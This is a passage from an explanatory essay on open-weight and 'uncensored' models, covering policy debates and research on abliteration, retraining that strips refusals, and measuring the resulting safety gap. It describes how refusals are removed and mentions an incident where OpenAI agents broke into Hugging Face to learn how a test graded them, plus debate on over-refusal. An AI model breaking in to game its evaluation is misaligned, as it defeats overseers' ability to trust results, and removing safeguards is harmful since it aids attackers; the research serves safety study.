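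To look for objections, Hartford asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to argue against him and then for him, and published the results in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. The rebuttal called the toaster comparison "flawed" because AI can affect whole societies, and raised the problem of extremist groups that want a model of their own. The counter-rebuttal argued that law enforcement should deal with extremists, and that society sets rules for drivers instead of banning cars. Hartford declared his own side "stronger and, of course, correct". But GPT-4 argued each side because he asked it to, so its support is not evidence that he is right. The driving example also helps his opponents at least as much, since governments test drivers before letting them on the road.

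The remaining argument is that users should be personally responsible for what they do with a model, and it is a serious one. Societies mostly punish misuse instead of restricting tools. This works best when the police can find the offender and when a penalty can deter the crime or a payment can repair the damage. It works less well against anonymous fraud and hardly at all against a deliberately released virus.

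The argument also gives authority to whoever owns the computer, who may not be the person using it. An employer could use the same reasoning to justify running a model that reports on its staff. And a right to alter one's own copy doesn't oblige anyone else to publish a version with the refusals already removed.

### Privacy and concentrated power

People who make the case today often put more weight on dependence than on refusals. Because Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 itself, it never had to send an outside company the attacker's data or the stolen credentials that data referred to. Customers of Fable 5 have to let Anthropic keep their traffic for 30 days. Those records help Anthropic catch attackers, but they also contain everyone else's conversations. Running one's own copy of a model is more private, although removing the copy's refusals doesn't add any privacy.

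Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, is more concerned with power. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports his objection that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, that will "lock in power structures forever". Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Cyber, which only approved customers can use, fit his description fairly well. The vendors would answer that they approve people who defend software that everybody uses, but the vendors still decide who gets access.

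Removing refusals does little about this inequality, because it works only on models that people can download, and the strongest models aren't among them. Lambert (2026), who supports open models, describes two further limits in *Open-source AI without Jensen*. Computing power is scarce, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI buy so much of it, so companies that run open models for customers have little room to compete on price. He also agrees with Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis that money alone won't produce a leading open model, because most of the best researchers work at a few labs. People who have downloaded a model don't depend on its maker until they need a better one, and then most of them have to wait for another large company to publish it.

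Governments have a similar worry. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block the distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Forlini recounts, and any foreign ministry that relied on an American model could conclude that it might lose access too. But a national model doesn't by itself give users control. A government that picks the model's values has taken over the vendor's role, and citizens who disagree with those values benefit only if they can also get the weights and change them.

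A more cynical complaint is that "safety" often means protecting the vendor. Hartford says alignment gives a company "political, legal, and PR protection", though he lists this among its benefits. Fable 5's filter against distillation is a better example, since it stops competitors from training on Claude's answers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends action against large-scale distillation as a matter of national security, because distillation helps Chinese companies get within months of the American frontier with fewer chips. Anthropic could have both commercial and security motives, and a filter that protects a company's reputation can still prevent harm.

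Supporters of open models also have money at stake. Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia until November 2026, acknowledged his own interest in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), saying that free AI "should be great for chips". Lambert adds that Nvidia wants to avoid depending on a few giant customers who might design their own chips. Since both sides have a financial interest, asking who stands to profit is unlikely to settle the argument.

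### Huang and Amodei

Huang had long argued for developing AI publicly. He said companies shouldn't build it "in a dark room" and then assure him it was safe (Fortune, 2025). The argument became urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as good as the best American ones, and reports spread that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open models.

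Huang told Axios that outside researchers can inspect open models, find weaknesses and build defences, whereas relying on a single model would create "one single point of attack". He also wanted Anthropic to offer Mythos to everyone and deal with problems through testing and quick fixes. In his first post on X, on 24 July, he promoted an open letter and wrote that open models "enable sovereignty" and that the world needs both open and closed models at the frontier, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*.

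Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes several of the arguments above in business language. It says customers should control their own data, adapt models to their needs and avoid getting locked into one supplier. It also argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them leaves critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". The letter acknowledges that developers lose control of weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace, but it opposes a ban because defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading lab that had declined to, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

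Amodei answered on Monday 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In the statement Anthropic published, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control. His greatest fear also concerns concentrated power, but in the hands of authoritarian governments, which might use AI to gain permanent military superiority or repress their people.

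Amodei disagreed about safety, writing that open weights may carry more risk because guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them. He rejected the idea that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories hedge their broadest claim, saying that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, but they state without qualification that open models strengthen defence and let many people develop safeguards. Amodei worried that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model is released, whether open or closed, with less capable models exempt.

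Huang seems to be right about software security, and Amodei about biology. A software company can write a patch and send it to millions of machines within days, but nobody can patch the human body that way. Hugging Face's experience also supports Huang's claim that defenders need strong models they can run themselves. His remedy of quick fixes suits Mythos as a hosted service, which is how he wanted Anthropic to offer it, but not weights that people have already downloaded.

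Amodei's tests could show what a model can do, but not whether defenders or attackers will gain more from it. That depends on who uses the model and how fast each side can act. Whoever sets the pass mark for the tests will also hold some of the power that Hartford wanted users to have.

The two men still disagreed in September, when both spoke at Dreamforce, a software conference. Amodei wanted the industry to check its own record, while Huang told the audience to run as fast as they could and said, "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia announced Huang's resignation on 12 November. Lambert expects much of the company's funding for open models to end without him. He also thinks that a major hack using a popular Chinese open-weight model will happen eventually, and that supporters of open models have lost the person best placed to argue against a hasty response.

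## The case that safety depends mostly on how a model is used

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing who is using it and for what. They compare building a model that can't be misused to building a computer that can't be used for bad things. They think it is mostly a mistake to look for safety in the model itself, as Huang and Amodei largely do. Huang wants outsiders to find a model's weaknesses, and Amodei wants tests before its release.

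### What the model doesn't know

Their main example is phishing, a fraud in which an email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. Suppose a thief asks a model for a message telling an accountant that a project is due today and she must open the attached schedule. The model can probably write it well, since Narayanan and Kapoor found in small tests that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But nothing in the message is harmful, and a real project manager might send the same words. The harm is in the attachment, which the thief adds later and has no reason to show the model.

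If the model writes the email, it helps the thief, but if it refuses, it also has to refuse the project manager, whose request looks the same. Better training can't solve this, because the request doesn't show which of them sent it. Jailbreaks are a different problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider potentially fixable. The thief doesn't need one, because he is asking for something the vendor wants the model to do.

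A propagandist can do much the same by asking for accurate summaries of news stories and adding the misleading context himself. The essay cites research finding that true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask about ordinary laboratory work, so to be sure of never helping, a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests.

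Anthropic came fairly close to that with Fable 5's biology filters. Its planned remedy, which also fits the argument, was to vet life scientists, as OpenAI vets cyber defenders, rather than teach the model to recognise an honest virologist. Vetting supplies the missing facts from outside the conversation.

### When refusing everyone is worth it

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse, in which they include students cheating on homework. They think it applies less strongly to accidents and biased answers. They also make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they credit safety training with reducing harmful and biased outputs and slowing down casual wrongdoers.

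They originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but changed their minds after a reader objected. A model can't tell whether the person in the picture agreed, so this is another case of missing context. They still think it worthwhile for a model to refuse to make any nude images, because honest users lose much less than they would if it refused to write emails.

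That turns a question about what a model can know into one about costs, which a small calculation can make clearer. Suppose that a share *p* of the people who make some request intend harm. Helping one of them adds harm *H* beyond what he could have done anyway, and helping an honest user brings a benefit *B*. If the model can't tell the two apart, refusing everyone is better when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

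If one in 10,000 people who ask for a persuasive email is a phisher, refusing everyone makes sense only if the harm from helping the phisher is more than 9,999 times the benefit to each honest user. It probably isn't, since the phisher could write the email without help. But if the request is for help with spreading a deadly virus, the harm could include millions of deaths, and refusing could be right even if almost everyone who asks is a harmless student. The model lacks context in both cases, so missing context is a good argument against refusing only when the possible damage is limited.

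### Defences where attacks land

If the model can't tell which emails are malicious, other defenses must. For phishing, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, and *AI as Normal Technology* also recommends protections in browsers and operating systems and training for staff. A scanner can examine the attachment that the thief kept from the model, and it also works on emails written without a model.

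For biology, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) recommends screening orders for synthetic biology products, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. It points out that these measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

Somebody has to build and pay for these defences, and until they do, a school with old, unpatched computers remains vulnerable. The 2024 essay acknowledges that such defences impose a great cost on the rest of society, and that no legal tool exists to make developers bear their share. The 2026 essay calls the US government's record on them underwhelming. The argument therefore gives better evidence of where defences would work than of whether they exist.

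Narayanan and Kapoor also want outsiders to lead red teaming, which means attacking a system to learn what it can do. A developer has good reason to look for embarrassing answers, because it can train them away, but much less reason to build the best possible hacking operation around its own model. If the operation worked, the developer would have to admit that it was releasing a model people could use for attacks the developer couldn't prevent. Outsiders could build such operations to give defenders early warning.

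They cite an OpenAI study as an example of what developers leave out. It compared people who used a language model to look for information about biological threats with people who used only the internet. They consider it better than earlier studies, which had no such comparison, but it didn't show whether AI could help someone get a laboratory, reagents and equipment. Outsiders aren't neutral either. Much of the early evidence on biological risk came from groups funded by a few organisations in the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI catastrophes.

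Governments have since taken on some of this testing. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for federal screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with the major laboratories to test for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, found no apparent plans to measure systematically how leading models respond to requests for help with a terrorist attack. Even a complete set of such tests would cover only part of what Narayanan and Kapoor proposed, because an attack can consist entirely of requests that look harmless.

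### Marginal risk

Narayanan and Kapoor would judge whether a model is safe to release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and other technology already make possible. For each kind of misuse, they would first assess what people can already do without the new model and how well existing defences cope, then what the release would change.

The method doesn't always favour openness. Narayanan, Kapoor and a large group of collaborators found that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, but substantial risk from sexual images made without consent. Both results date from 2024 or earlier, and the method requires a new assessment when models improve.

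The estimated harm from releasing a model's weights depends heavily on what release is compared with. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* compares releasing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs with biological weapons with a world in which only well-guarded hosted models have such abilities. It estimates that release would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of those deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, whose death toll the paper puts at about 30 million. If all the deaths came from such a pandemic, the added chance would be about one in 300 each year.

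The estimate also uses marginal reasoning, but its answer on biology is very different from Narayanan and Kapoor's. Their baseline is what anyone can already find online, while the estimate's is a world with strong safeguards. They also distrust figures of this kind, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model from which to calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe. That is a fair criticism of the number, but a government that allows the release is also relying on some view of the odds, even if unstated.

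The baseline for comparison can also shift. If each of ten releases raises some risk by 10% over the one before, each increase looks minor, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.6. Anyone who uses the method to justify a series of releases should therefore also compare each one with a fixed baseline.

### Between the vendor and the user

If safety depends mostly on use, publishing a model's weights matters less than Amodei fears. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that there "might not be a big difference" in safety between open and closed release. A thief gains little from a model without refusals if an ordinary model will already write his phishing email. Narayanan and Kapoor share Hartford's complaint that refusals get in the way of innocent people, but they don't rely on his claim that owners should decide what their models do.

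Yet supporters of this view accept that vendors have an important advantage. A vendor can review everything an account has done, which makes misuse much easier to recognize than it is from a single request. One email about a deadline gives no sign of fraud, but four hundred such emails to the staff of one company, each in the name of a different manager, strongly suggest it. If the company reports the fraud, the vendor can search its logs for the same text. A human analyst can also spend more time on a case than a filter can. The risk of losing an account or being prosecuted may deter some people from misusing the model.

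*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) likewise ranks detection above prevention. This makes sense for fraud, where catching someone after the tenth email can save the next thousand people, but less sense for a virus, where an attacker may need to succeed only once.

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor said that vendors disclosed too little for anyone to know how well their monitoring for misuse worked. They suggested requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. This would cover companies that rent out access to open-weight models, but not people who misuse a copy they run themselves.

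*AI as Normal Technology* leans towards giving users control. It contrasts nonproliferation, which limits who can get powerful AI, with resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Nonproliferation puts control as high up as possible, with governments or developers, while resilience usually leaves it with the organisations and people who use the model. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly reject nonproliferation, including limits on fine-tuning by other developers. They warn that when many products depend on one model, a single flaw in it can expose them all.

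They also oppose giving models more personal data, such as a user's search history, so the models can judge intent. The data might supply some of the missing context, but sharing it would break the security rule that a program should have access only to what it needs, and it would give attackers more to steal. This position is in some tension with their praise for account review, which also depends on somebody keeping records of what people do.

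### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, answered their essay in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He thought it made some important points and some incorrect ones. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and sometimes on the system around it or the setting where people use it. He writes that choosing the right place takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling one out don't help.

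Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded part of this. Their title is more sweeping than their essay, which accepts that models should refuse some requests. Still, O'Keefe's version is the better guide to practice, because what is lost by refusing to help with an email is so different from what is lost by refusing to help with a virus. A refusal can also be useful even if a determined person gets around it.

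Two weeks later, in a post in the newsletter *Jural Networks*, he also questioned a common argument for openness. He argued that wide access to a technology can increase risk even when the technology favours defence.

Theory gives some support to building judgement into the model as well. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that no outside filter can catch every harmful use of every model. Some models accept harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from harmless ones, and some harmful answers get past any efficient filter. The proof uses specially constructed models, so it rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show that filters often fail in practice. The paper concludes that a model's judgement can't be separated from its intelligence, but even a model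 with excellent judgement wouldn't know what was in the thief's attachment.

### Models that do the work themselves

The 2024 essay mostly imagined a person carrying out an attack with a model's help. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor restated the phishing example as a chain of tasks: searching social media, choosing targets, writing the emails and using stolen passwords to get into accounts. They said that none of these tasks is malicious in itself, and that only the attacker's own software connects them. But using stolen passwords looks criminal by itself.

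An agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, may now handle every step of an attack. It can then see the search, the email and the stolen password together, which gives it much more evidence of misuse. An attacker can respond by splitting the work between accounts or models, or by lying about its purpose, as attackers did when they passed off break-ins as legitimate defence. The argument that a model lacks the context to recognise misuse therefore still holds for careful attackers, but is weaker for those who give the whole task to one agent.

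Hacking poses a further challenge to this view. Anthropic's model card, quoted in *Claude Mythos #2*, describes Mythos Preview finding previously unknown software flaws with minimal human steering. In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that automated tools had long been better than people at finding flaws. Those tools were free to everyone, and defenders used them well. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that AI might still shift the balance towards attackers and leave schools, hospitals and power grids exposed. But they thought restrictions could delay this by only a few months, because open-weight models were that close behind. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) thought the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had reached a similar conclusion. He read their June warning as a sign that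 they no longer believed anyone could keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users.

By September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) believed they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they wrote that agents might tip the balance towards attackers and called for urgent action. This weakens their earlier reassurance about open models, but it makes their advice about patching and other defences more pressing.

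The attack on Hugging Face is harder to fit into their original argument. Hundreds of OpenAI agents broke in to find out how a test was grading them. No human was hiding a harmful purpose from the model, and the failure came at least partly from the model's own behaviour. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that known methods of control (security measures that limit what an agent can do) would have prevented the incident. They expect extra spending on control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes an earlier version of this view and denies that control is enough without alignment.

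Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), is milder than their 2024 title. It favours a broad set of defences, with resilience at the centre and alignment as one part. O'Keefe could agree with most of this position.

In biology, the claim that dangerous information is already online has become less convincing, because no search engine could have supplied Fable 5's predictions about gene-therapy viruses. The claim about physical obstacles holds up better, since an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Narayanan and Kapoor now emphasize these more than the information. Defenders therefore have more chances to stop a biological attack than a cyberattack, much of which an agent can carry out from a computer, but a mistake in biology could kill far more people. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major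 AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. As long as screening of orders and materials has gaps, a model's refusal may be one of the few obstacles an attacker faces, and anyone with a copy of the weights can try to remove it.

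## What happens to a model when its refusals are removed

People who publish models without refusals usually say that the change removes the refusals and leaves everything else intact. If that is right, users can rely on the original model's test results and need only decide whether they can do without its refusals. The evidence supports the claim fairly well for knowledge and ordinary skills, but less well for how a model weighs uncertain evidence, describes its own workings or replies to someone in distress. Users should therefore treat an altered model as similar to the original but not identical, and test it separately.

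### One feature behind many refusals

A model produces a large set of numbers, its internal signals, at each step of reading a request and writing an answer. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights, and found in each a single pattern in these signals that goes with refusing. The models stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers suppressed this pattern, and refused even harmless ones when they strengthened it. Someone who has the weights can make the suppression permanent, which is called abliteration.

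Safety tuning seems to leave a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects in place and add a fairly simple mechanism that keeps the model from using that knowledge.

Removing a model's refusals barely changed its scores for general knowledge and reasoning, and its answers to harmless requests were nearly identical. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite popular misconceptions, on which the largest model in each family lost 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points. Some of those questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse, so the drop may be part of the same change as the loss of refusals. An altered model also answered incoherently when asked about its own refusals.

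Later work found a more complex structure. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified families of related patterns, spanning up to five dimensions, in which any pattern can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal in three small models, including refusals of hate speech and of questions too incomplete to answer. The kinds had different patterns but shared a core.

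Some refusals are honest responses to requests a model can't fulfill, so it matters to users how broadly refusals are removed. When Joad and colleagues suppressed the pattern for safety refusals, the models refused far fewer harmful requests but still declined roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. A broader removal suppressed those refusals too. Two models advertised as having no refusals may therefore differ in whether they still decline tasks they can't do.

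*Minionese* (2026), which reviews this research, describes recognising harm and refusing as separate mechanisms in a model. Under some jailbreaks, the model's internal signals still mark a request as harmful while the model answers it.

### A task with nothing to refuse

General test scores measure what a model can do, and could easily miss a change in how it tends to decide. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) looked for such a change in a task that never leads to refusals. In Fafuła's simulated investment fund, where AI models play the staff, each model tested played the research director, who reads analysts' briefs and a debate transcript, then bets on whether a share price will rise or fall over the coming week. The models have no real skill at this task, and their bets are close to a coin flip. If one model bets on a rise more often than another after reading the same material,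 the likely reason is a difference in inclination.

The experiment used Google's Gemma 4 26B, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B and a version of each altered by the same outside developer. Each model made five decisions a week on each of 60 Warsaw companies for 18 weeks, for a combined 21,600 decisions. The two original models never refused in their 10,800 decisions, so any change in the altered versions can't have been a loss of refusals on this task.

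Fafuła preregistered three predictions, writing them down before collecting the data so that they couldn't be chosen to fit the results. One prediction held, as the altered models were more optimistic than their originals. They bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 for Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). The intervals treat each week as a single observation, which is sensible because shares tend to move together.

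Each altered model received the same evidence as its original, so the 15.4% rise in Warsaw's main index over the period doesn't explain the difference between them. The altered models were also more optimistic than the originals in the weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

The second prediction was that the altered models would state very low confidence less often. The test couldn't settle this, because none of the four models stated it in more than 0.2% of decisions. The third was that the altered models would use fewer words of doubt when they had to write a sentence criticising their own decision. They did, but Fafuła had not fixed the list of words in advance as planned, so this result is exploratory and needs to be tested again.

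| Change from original to altered model | Gemma | Qwen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points | Confirmed |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words | Exploratory |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 | Exploratory |
| Words of concession per 100 words | 0.79 to 2.18 | 1.29 to 2.28 | Exploratory |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 | Exploratory |

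Whether the altered models expressed less doubt depends on which words are counted. Both used fewer words such as "risk" and "uncertain" but more words such as "although" and "despite". If both groups of words count, expressions of doubt fell in Qwen but rose slightly in Gemma. Both models also gave slightly longer justifications, by a few words per decision.

Stated confidence fell for Gemma and rose for Qwen. Fafuła considers this the most surprising result, since the same developer had altered both models. It also counts against the idea that removing refusals simply makes a model bolder, which should have raised confidence in both. But Gemma's average fell by less than 0.01. The share of Gemma's decisions with confidence of 0.60 or lower rose from 16% to 30%, which is better evidence of a real change, although Fafuła chose that threshold after seeing the data.

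Neither altered model had become generally worse at the job. Both always answered in the required format, and when Fafuła repeated a case, they were about as consistent as the originals. The altered Gemma was a little vaguer about what would change its answer, naming a concrete price or level 85% of the time instead of 95%. Its trades looked better only because it did well when the market rose; it did worse than the original when the market fell.

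The paper is a draft by a single researcher, and its evidence comes from only one task, in Polish, with models playing one role over 18 weeks. The same developer made both altered versions, and the exact method isn't fully public. The optimism might be a general tendency to be agreeable, which a financial task can't distinguish from optimism about shares. Still, the main result held in two model families and among both large and mid-sized companies, and an ordinary benchmark would probably never have detected it.

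Fafuła also came close to publishing a false result. In an earlier trial, the original and altered models had been compressed in different ways, and the altered one no longer seemed to express doubt. With uncompressed models, the altered Gemma stated lower confidence instead. Fafuła later found that an outdated message-formatting file supplied with the altered Gemma had garbled its instructions, so he discarded that model's results and ran it again. Someone who downloads an altered model may get faults like these along with the intended change, and could easily mistake their effects for those of removing refusals.

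### Edited and retrained models

A developer can remove refusals by editing the weights directly, as in abliteration, or by retraining the model on examples that include harmful answers. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compared the two methods in six models with 4 to 14 billion weights. Three were ordinary chat models and three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

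Across seven tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions, the edited models lost an average of 2.2% of their original scores, while the retrained models lost 13.4%. Retraining lowered one Llama model's score for following instructions from 79.9 to 30.9, but the edited version scored 80.3. The edits harmed reasoning models more, and two of them lost more than 5%.

The same contrast appears in how often models make false statements. Halloran used TruthfulQA again, along with a test in which models summarise long council discussions and a judge checks the summaries against the transcript. The table gives the average change in the rate of false or unsupported answers.

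| Test | Edited models | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Popular misconceptions | +3.6 points | +8.9 points |
| Summaries of discussions | −1.7 points | +41.2 points |

The first row agrees well with Arditi and colleagues' result from two years earlier. In the second row, the edited models did slightly better on average than the originals, while retraining made the summaries very unreliable. Some of that damage may have little to do with refusals, because most of the retraining text was harmless and unrelated to these tasks. Gentler retraining might do less damage.

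The edited models were also more dangerous because they stayed competent. Halloran found that they generally gave more effective help with harmful tasks than the originals or the retrained models, and that retraining sometimes left a model less capable of harm than before. Both criminals and crime novelists who need a working assistant would therefore prefer the edited models.

Neither method removed refusals reliably. Each worked better than the other on three of the six models, and one edited reasoning model still refused 71% of harmful requests, down from 81%. Further training on ordinary instructions brought back some refusals in every edited model. Users therefore can't tell how many refusals remain in a model from a label that says it has none.

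### Crisis messages and self-reports

Some refusals do harm, which is one of the better reasons for wanting to remove them. A model that declines to talk with someone about their suicidal thoughts may leave that person alone with them. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight models posts about suicide and self-harm from social media. Phi-4-mini declined to engage with between 21% and 28% of the posts, depending on the collection, and Llama 3.1 8B with between 10% and 19%. Most of the other models rarely declined.

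Goel and colleagues suppressed the general pattern for refusing harmful requests in these two models, and the models engaged with more of the posts. But the replies weren't reliably safer, and in several cases they were riskier. A reply counted as risky if, for example, it ignored the person's distress or agreed with a harmful belief. An AI judge scored the replies against a checklist, and a model that passes it could still respond badly to a real person.

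Clinicians wrote instructions for the models on how to acknowledge distress, ask about immediate safety and point to human help. Adding these instructions lowered both refusals and risk with the models' safety tuning still in place, and did more good in these conversations than removing refusals. This is evidence against Hartford's view that users need a model without built-in values before they can add their own.

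Removing refusals also affects what models report about their own workings. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers planted a concept such as "bread" in Gemma 3 27B's internal signals and asked whether it noticed anything. The original model reported 10.8% of the planted concepts and never raised a false alarm. A version with its refusals removed reported 63.8%, but raised false alarms in 7.3% of the trials where nothing was planted. The researchers suspect that training taught the original to deny having thoughts or internal states.

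Another kind of self-report got worse. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), researchers put words into models' replies and asked the models whether they had intended them. Six models claimed the planted words less often than their own, but removing their refusals almost eliminated this difference. An auditor who asks an altered model why it gave a strange answer should therefore put little trust in the reply.

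The researchers also tried random edits, which reduced the difference in some models, though by less, so part of the effect seems to come from changing the model in any way. Fafuła made no such comparison, so some of the extra optimism might also appear after an edit unrelated to refusals. This matters for explaining the result, but matters little to someone choosing a model, because the edited model is more optimistic whatever the cause.

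### Measuring what refusals hold back

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure of how much danger a model's refusals prevent. A direct test would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing those would be risky, so they combined two other tests. One is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, with questions harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The other measures how often a model complies with openly dangerous requests.

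The score for effective dangerous capabilities is a model's accuracy on the first test multiplied by its rate of compliance on the second. The safety gap is the score without safeguards minus the score with them. In an invented example, a model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly, and removing its refusals raises its compliance from 5% to 95%. Its score rises from 3.5% to 66.5%, so the safety gap is 63 percentage points.

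- Score before removal: 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035
- Score after removal: 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665
- Safety gap: 0.665 − 0.035 = 0.63

The score rises nineteenfold although the model has learned nothing new. Dombrowski and colleagues found much the same in real models, where removing refusals hardly changed accuracy on the knowledge test. They also had a judge rate the models' answers to trivia questions. Consistent with Halloran's results, the edited models' answers were about as good as before, while the retrained models' ratings typically fell by 10 to 30 points. Retraining on harmless examples also weakened refusals, so a model can lose some of its safety by accident.

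The next table applies the calculation to their biology results for edited models. It gives the gap as calculated before rounding.

| Model and size in billions of weights | Score before | Score after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
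| Qwen 2.5, 7 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The gap generally widens as models get larger, as Dombrowski and colleagues conclude, but not steadily. It is smaller for the 70-billion Llama than for the 8-billion one, because the larger model complied with 18% of the dangerous requests before anyone altered it. More than half of the growth between the smallest and largest Qwen models in the table comes from the larger originals being better at refusing, and the rest from larger models being more dangerous once their refusals are removed. Because the gap measures the change from the original model, a model with no safeguards would have no gap, however dangerous it was.

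The score after removal is therefore the better guide to the risk of publishing a model's weights. It rises with model size in both families, but it is a rough measure. The knowledge questions have four possible answers, so a model that guessed every time and never refused would score about 0.25. Knowing the right answer to a harmless question is also much easier than guiding someone through a dangerous procedure. Dombrowski and colleagues accept that the score may overstate the danger if models do worse on dangerous questions than on harmless ones.

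The gap also compares a model only with itself. It leaves out what people could already do with other models or a search engine, so it can't show marginal risk, the standard that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. A large gap in a weak model might matter little.

The measure does show that testing a model with its refusals intact can badly underestimate what people can do with it after release. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found little public evidence that the leading developers of open-weight models tested for this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes analysing such models under malicious retraining as "uncommon in practice", and adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. The Llama and Qwen models in the table date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how dangerous today's much stronger open-weight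 models would be without refusals.

### Telling an altered model from the original

Someone who tries an edited model for an afternoon would probably notice only that it refuses less. It no longer refuses most harmful requests and may be somewhat less cautious about popular falsehoods, but it keeps nearly all its knowledge and its ability to follow instructions. Users may notice the changes in a retrained model sooner, because it may ignore instructions or invent facts. No single answer would reveal a change like the extra optimism in Fafuła's experiment, because the original model might have given the same answer.

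To find such a change, a user has to run both versions on the same material, preferably from their own work, and count the results. A lender might give each version the same borderline applications and compare how many each approves. The comparison needs many cases. Suppose two versions behave identically and each approves half of all applications. If each judges a different set of 100 applications, their approval rates will differ by 12 percentage points or more about one time in ten, just by chance. With 1,000 applications each, a difference that large would almost never happen.

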